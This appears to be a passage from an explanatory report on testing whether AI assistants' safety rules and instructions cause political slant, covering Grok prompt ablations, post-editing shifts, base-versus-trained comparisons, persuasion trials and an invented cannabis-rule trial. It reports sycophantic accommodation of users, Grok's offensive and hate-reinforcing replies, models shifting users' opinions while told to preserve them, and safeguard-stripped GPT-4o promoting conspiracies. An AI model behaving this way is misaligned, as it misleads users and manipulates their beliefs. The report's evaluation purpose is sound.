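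Calculating the average change separately for each side makes it possible to distinguish the two faults:

> fixed slant = (supporters' change + opponents' change) / 2

> sycophancy = (supporters' change − opponents' change) / 2

In the last row, supporters changed by 0 and opponents by −10, so the fixed slant is −5 and the sycophancy is 5. This assumes that sycophancy is equally strong on both sides, which is doubtful given the conflicting results above. If an assistant accommodated only opponents, the formula would count half of that accommodation as a fixed slant.

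The evaluator also needs to weight the two sides equally. If three-quarters of an assistant's users supported legalisation, five points of sycophancy would raise average support by 2.5 points (0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5), which could look like a slant towards legalisation.

For a rule about health warnings on cannabis, an evaluator should report the results for supporters and opponents separately. The assistant might give everyone the same warning, or it might soften the warning for supporters and stress it for opponents. In the second case, the people most likely to use cannabis might get the weakest safety advice.

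### What field audits lack

CITP measured what ChatGPT wrote, not what participants believed afterwards. Asking about their beliefs at the end wouldn't have isolated the effect of memory, because they read all the answers before deciding what to share. Researchers would need to randomly assign each person to one memory setting and ask for their opinions before and after.

They would also need many more people, because a tilt of 0.1 standard deviations in the text would probably change beliefs by much less than that. If the effect on beliefs were d = 0.02, for example, each group would need about 39,000 participants, by the formula given earlier (15.7/d²).

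Field auditors also can't see the rules behind an answer. If ChatGPT adds a caveat about postal voting for one user but not another, the cause could be a rule on election safety, something in the user's memory or chance. Checking later is difficult too, because assistants change often and researchers typically can't recover past answers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Cen and colleagues found that several Claude and GPT models' answers changed abruptly on 3 September 2024, and they couldn't trace the change to any known update.

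CITP could isolate the effect of memory because ChatGPT lets users turn it off. The same method wouldn't work for a rule about health warnings, which users can't turn off.

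## Testing whether a safety rule causes the slant

An evaluator who has the text of an assistant's instructions can delete a rule, ask the same questions again, and compare the answers. Because the questions don't change, they can't be the cause of a difference in the answers.

### One guideline in Grok's instructions

The clearest published example concerns "Explain this post", a button on the social network X that asks Grok, xAI's assistant, for context on somebody's post. X publishes the instructions behind the button. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, used them to trace a pro-life slant to a single guideline. The test had five steps:

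1. They chose 78 posts about abortion, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, each from a different account.
2. They put each post into X's published template and sent it to Grok 4.1 Fast, which returned three one-sentence claims. They did this five times per post, which gave 1,170 claims.
3. GPT-5.4 labelled each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.
4. They calculated how much more often Grok backed pro-life posts than pro-choice ones, and how much more often it contradicted pro-choice posts than pro-life ones.
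5. They repeated the test four times, each time leaving out one of the template's four guidelines.

With all four guidelines in place, 35% of the claims about pro-choice posts supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a gap of 24 percentage points in support (plausible range 9 to 38) and 4 points in opposition (1 to 8).

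Grok's third guideline is to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". "Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unfashionable opinions. Adding this guideline to the other three widened the gap in support by 20 points and the gap in opposition by 5. Without it, neither gap was statistically significant. None of the other guidelines significantly widened both gaps.

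The 24-point gap shrank when the researchers deleted one sentence and kept the posts the same, a change that differences between the posts can't explain. An ordinary audit would have measured only the original gap, and a defender of Grok could have replied that the pro-life posts happened to contain more claims that evidence supports.

The labels record which side a claim helps but not whether it is true, so some of the extra pro-life claims may have been accurate and relevant. The posts date from 2016 and cover one topic. The guideline is an editorial instruction with no safety purpose, so the result shows that the method works but not that safety rules cause slant.

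Deleting one rule at a time can also miss a cause. If two rules both tell an assistant to mention health risks, deleting either one may change nothing, so an evaluator should also test each rule alone, with the others removed. A rule may also contain several instructions, in which case deleting the whole rule doesn't show which one caused the slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't test whether "based" or "challenging mainstream narratives" caused most of the effect. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a way to search for the words in a prompt that make the output lean politically.

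### Ruling out the effect of any change at all

Rewording a prompt often changes a language model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares the effect of a meaningful edit with the effect of paraphrases. If deleting the cannabis rule moves the average answer by 6 points on a slant scale, and rewording the rule moves it by 5, the evaluator has little reason to think that the rule's content matters. The evaluator can also replace the deleted rule with an irrelevant one of the same length, such as an instruction to use metric units. In the Grok test, the three other deletions served as a partial control of this kind.

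Developers can run such tests quickly. On 8 July 2025, Grok began posting offensive replies on X, including praise for Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update had restored some old instructions for 16 hours. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had run "multiple ablations" (tests that remove one part at a time) and found three lines responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to match the tone of the post and to reply like a human. Neither mentions politics, but xAI said they led Grok to reinforce any leanings users had already shown, including hate speech. An evaluator who checked the instructions only for political content would have missed both. The statement gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much each line contributed.

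The *New York Times* tested whole sets of instructions instead of single lines. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had published over time. By 11 July 2025, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a *Times* passage reporting that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. An average over all 41 questions would have hidden much of these opposing shifts. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, answered more neutrally. That supports the view that the instructions caused the slant, although each update changed several lines at once.

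### An instruction that doesn't work

A rule can also fail to produce the behaviour it prescribes. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to keep "the user's voice and meaning". LinkedIn offered a similar writing tool for more than two years. The researchers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using software that compares a text with human-written examples from both sides. They then subtracted the original's score from the edited version's.

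The edits shifted opinions on nearly every topic. Google's Gemma 3 12B, the model described in most detail, shifted improved posts in favour of every topic except atheism. The topics included feminism, action on climate change, and both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Making posts about both candidates more favourable isn't taking a side between them, so some of the shift may come from a habit of sounding enthusiastic, especially as one prompt asked the model to make the post "more engaging". Even so, someone who writes a lukewarm post in favour of gun control ends up with a firmer one than they intended.

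The researchers also asked each model directly for a statement on each topic. The opinions in these statements correlated only moderately with the shifts (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but made users' posts less favourable. An evaluator who wants to know how a rule affects editing therefore has to test editing itself rather than rely on a model's answers to direct questions.

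### How a small shift could grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model to ask what happens when many people read each other's edited posts. If x is a writer's opinion on the scale from 0 to 1, the opinion that readers see is

> f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here m is the share of the original opinion that remains after the edit, and v is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. If m is 1, the edit has no effect. The smaller m is, the closer the edit moves each opinion to v.

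In each round, people combine the opinion they started with and the edited opinions of those they follow. If s is the weight they put on their own first opinion, then

> new opinion = s × first opinion + (1 − s) × average edited opinion of others

For example, if everyone starts at 0.5, with s = 0.2, m = 0.9 and v = 0.7, the first edit turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. After reading the edited posts, everyone's opinion is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. They write new posts based on that opinion, and the AI edits those too.

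| Round | Opinion everyone holds | Opinion in the edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.552 |
| Long run | 0.557 | 0.571 |

The opinions settle near 0.557, so a single edit that adds 0.02 leads to a long-run shift of 0.057, nearly three times as large. When everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is evenly balanced, the multiplier is

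> (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

In the example, the multiplier is 0.8/0.28, or 2.86. But if people put half the weight on their first opinion (s = 0.5), the multiplier is 0.91, so the long-run shift is slightly smaller than the shift from a single edit. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using Gemma to edit posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one.

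No one has tested these multipliers on people. They depend on the assumptions that readers respond to an edited post as they would to the writer's real opinion, and that they get no news from anywhere else. Still, the model gives a reason not to dismiss an effect just because it is small. A trial in which each person reads one answer measures something like the first 0.02, and can't show whether repeated use and discussion would multiply or reduce it.

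### Before and after training

Developers put many safety rules into a model through training, so an evaluator can't delete them from a prompt. The closest substitute is to compare a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, with the version trained to follow instructions. Several studies have done this, and their results seem to conflict.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), the base models were near the political centre on American survey questions, while their instruction-trained versions answered almost like strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found base models close to neutral and instruction-trained ones clearly further left. The changes were smaller and less consistent in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), where instruction training had a small or moderate effect on most questions and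 reversed the slant on some.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found that training made a model more balanced. Tam gave the base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences to complete. The base version completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The trained version called abortion a complex and sensitive topic, listed arguments for and against, and described the Medicare for All proposal.

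Tam attributes the conflict to the survey format, which makes a model agree or disagree even when it would normally give both sides. The same training could then produce left-leaning survey answers and balanced open-ended ones.

A base model's apparent neutrality is also suspect, because base models are bad at answering questions. The survey study dropped one, Mistral Nemo, which answered "Support" to every question when that option came first and "Oppose" when the order was reversed. Averaged over both orders, its answers would look perfectly centrist.

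The slant may also predate any safety training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, a model whose developer has published the training data for each stage. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the first stage and by 6.3 to 1 in the examples that taught the model to follow instructions. The model's positions on eight policy issues leaned the same way at every stage, and only their strength changed. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the documents caused the positions. But if the pattern holds in other models, deleting a safety rule would often leave some slant, and an evaluator should compare the rule's effect with that remaining slant rather than with perfect neutrality.

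None of these comparisons isolates safety training, because turning a base model into an assistant teaches it to answer questions, write politely, be useful and avoid harm all at once. *Aligning to What?* (2025) comes closer because it includes models trained on harmlessness and safety data. It found little change in prejudice against African American English, but it did not measure political slant.

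A better comparison would use a model with everything except the safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one, a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained on data without refusals and then rewarded for answering every request. Asking this version and the ordinary one matched political questions would show how OpenAI's safety training as a whole affects GPT-4o's slant, but not how any single rule does.

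### Trials that change a rule and measure beliefs

All the tests so far examined only text. To find out whether a rule changes what people think, researchers have to randomly assign people to an assistant with or without the rule.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, made two versions of GPT-4o that followed different moral principles. One followed deontology, which judges actions by rules such as never using a person as a means, and the other followed utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone and a week later discussed the same dilemmas with one of the versions.

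Each version moved people towards its own principle. Afterwards the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in deontological leaning and d = 0.98 in utilitarian leaning, both large effects. Two weeks later, without further contact with the assistant, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to views on contentious policies.

These results show that a rule about how an assistant reasons can change how its users reason. But the rule applied to every sentence of a long conversation about morality, and participants were tested on the same dilemmas they had discussed. A health warning in an answer about drug law would have far less influence. Also, no group used GPT-4o without either principle, so the study doesn't show which way its defaults would have moved people.

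*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a safety rule. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to GPT-4o, which argued for or against it. In one experiment, the researchers also instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far participants' belief moved in the direction GPT-4o was arguing, on a scale from 0 to 100.

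| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed by extra training | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Ordinary version with the accuracy rule | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The accuracy rule removed more than half of the harmful effect and did not detectably change the useful one, which is what a developer would want from a safety rule. Part of the drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o stopped arguing for the theory and often argued against it instead.

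In the first two rows, OpenAI's own safeguards made no statistically significant difference to how well GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories (p = .106). The plausible range for their benefit runs from slightly below zero to 3.9 points, so they may have helped a little or not at all. A developer who defends a slanted answer by citing a safety rule should therefore have to show that the rule works.

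Costello and colleagues recruited a separate group of people for each row, so they didn't randomly assign the rule. Differences between the groups could explain some, but probably not most, of the gap between the second and third rows. The model was also told to persuade, so this wasn't a test of default answers.

Other experiments changed what users saw rather than a safety rule in the assistant's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomised whether people saw a warning before the conversation, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) randomised whether they saw a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared styles of refusal but asked people for their views of the assistant, not of any issue. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed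 115 people medical answers with and without disclaimers. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, and the study didn't vary them independently of the answers' accuracy or tone.

No published trial seems to have switched a safety rule on and off at random and then measured users' beliefs about a contested question.

### A trial of the cannabis rule

The trial described here is constructed, and all its results are invented. It compares three versions of one assistant:

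- **Rule on:** the assistant mentions health risks whenever drugs come up.
- **Rule off:** an irrelevant rule of the same length replaces the health rule.
- **Narrow rule:** the assistant mentions health risks only when the user asks how to take a drug or says they are going to.

Each participant uses one version, chosen at random, for the whole session. They first discuss whether cannabis should be legal. They then imagine that a friend has offered them a cannabis biscuit. They can ask the assistant anything about it, or nothing.

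The option to ask nothing matters because some people thinking of trying the drug may ask only about the law. If the trial made everyone ask the practical question, everyone with the narrow rule would get the warning, and the trial would miss the people whom that rule fails to protect.

The evaluator measures hazardous advice, risk knowledge and policy opinion. For hazardous advice, pharmacists who don't know which version wrote an answer mark any that could lead to an overdose, such as one that suggests a second piece after 40 minutes. Risk knowledge is whether participants say they would wait long enough before eating more. Policy opinion is their support for legalisation on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants answer the opinion question at the end of the session, because a warning about the biscuit could also affect their opinion, but before the knowledge questions, which might remind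 them of the risks.

| Version | Practical answers with hazardous advice | Participants who would wait long enough | Average support for legalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule off | 9% | 45% | 52.0 |
| Rule on | 2% | 70% | 48.5 |
| Narrow rule | 2% | 70% | 52.0 |

In these results, the broad rule lowers support for legalisation by 3.5 points, while the narrow rule gives the same protection without lowering support. The shift in opinion was therefore not needed to prevent harm, so it does not meet the necessity standard.

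If instead only 60% of people with the narrow rule would wait long enough, the broad rule would be protecting some people who never asked about the biscuit. The developer could then try another version that adds one sentence of safety advice to the end of answers about the law. If no version protected people as well with less leaning, the evaluator would have to weigh the extra protection against the 3.5 points, using a limit set before the trial.

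If 70% of people would wait long enough even with the rule off, the model must be giving good warnings without it, and the rule would be shifting opinion without getting more people to wait. If the narrow rule also lowered support to 48.5, the practical warning itself would be changing people's views on the law, and restricting the rule to practical questions would not remove the slant.

### How many people the trial needs

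With a standard deviation of 25 points, a 3.5-point shift is an effect size (d) of 0.14, the same as the difference between GPT-4o's default history summaries and Wikipedia's. The numbers below give an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion at the usual 5% significance level.

| What the evaluator wants to show | People needed |
|---|---|
| The broad rule changes opinion by d = 0.14 | 800 per group |
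| The rule's effect differs by 0.14 between two kinds of user | 1,600 in each of four cells |
| The narrow rule's effect on opinion lies within 0.1 of zero | About 1,700 per group |

The second row applies if the evaluator suspects that the rule moves supporters of legalisation more than opponents. The four cells are supporters and opponents, each with the rule on and off. The evaluator calculates the rule's effect for each side and subtracts one from the other. Both effects contain random error, so each cell needs twice as many people as in a simple comparison, or 6,400 people in total. If the effects differed by only 0.07, the trial would need four times as many people.

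Evaluators are most likely to get the third row wrong. A trial may find no statistically significant effect of the narrow rule on opinion just because it was too small. The effect counts as negligible only if its 90% plausible range fits inside limits set beforehand, here a d of 0.1, or 2.5 points, in either direction. If the true effect were exactly zero, the range would fit about 28% of the time with 800 people per group and 80% of the time with 1,700.

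Since the third comparison needs the most people per group, the basic trial would have three groups of 1,700, or 5,100 people in total. If the trial also asked for people's opinions before the session, and those answers had a correlation of 0.8 with their answers afterward, it would need only 36% as many people, or about 610 per group. But people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to seem consistent, so it would be better to ask a week before the session, as Lyu and colleagues did.

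The evaluator must also show that the narrow rule protects people about as well as the broad one. If about 70% of people would wait long enough under both rules, the evaluator needs about 1,040 people per group to show that the narrow rule is no more than 5 percentage points worse. The trial already has that many. Hazardous advice is rarer, so the evaluator needs more cases, about 2,400 answers per version, to show that a 2% rate rises by no more than one percentage point under the narrow rule. The evaluator can generate these answers without participants by asking the assistant practical questions.

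Every participant should also get a newly generated answer. If the evaluator generated only one answer per version and showed it to everyone, one chance phrasing could produce the whole effect, and recruiting more people wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### When harm and opinion can't be separated

The narrow rule works for cannabis because how to take it and whether it should be legal are different questions. For raw milk, the two questions are much more closely related, because the risk of infection is relevant to both. So an evaluator can't call a change of opinion about the law unnecessary just because a warning caused it.

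The evaluator can keep the information the same and vary only its presentation. One version would mention the infections once, next to the arguments about liberty and small farms. Another would open with the infections and mention them repeatedly. If both versions left readers equally well informed about the danger but the second changed their opinions more, the difference came from emphasis.

In other cases, the belief itself is the harm. Someone who decides that vaccines cause autism may leave a child unprotected, so a rule that corrects this belief has to change minds to work. The evaluator should test whether people end up closer to what the evidence supports. Checking individual statements is not enough. Costello and colleagues found that even with the accuracy rule, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 5.1 points, because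 GPT-4o could select true facts that pointed to a false conclusion.

The evaluator should count only harm that could follow from what users do with the answer in their own lives, such as taking a second cannabis biscuit too soon. Otherwise, a developer could argue that an answer that lowers support for legalising cannabis prevents harm, because legalisation might increase use and more use would mean more overdoses. People on every side of a political dispute believe that their opponents' policies would hurt someone, so accepting this argument would make the test useless. How the law affects overdoses is part of the contested question, and the assistant should set out the evidence on it without choosing the conclusion.

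### Who could run the trial

Tsirtsis and colleagues could test Grok's guidelines because X had published them. For most assistants, outsiders see only the answers. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, playing invented users with different politics. All six would side with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but some held back on abortion. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a policy rather than an inability to take sides. But he points out that an outsider usually can't tell whether training, a system prompt or a separate filter produced the behaviour.

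Outsiders can still imitate part of the trial by writing the cannabis rule into the system prompt of a model they reach through an API. This measures the effect of adding the rule, but not the effect of a rule the developer has already trained into the model. An instruction such as "do not mention health risks" would leave the trained rule in place and conflict with it, and the answers might be worse than those of a model with neither.

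To test a rule the model learned in training, the developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the rule and one without, and compare them, much as a test of consistency training compares a model before and after that training. This is expensive for a frontier model, so the developer could first test the rule on a small model and run the full comparison only if the rule has an effect on slant worth measuring.
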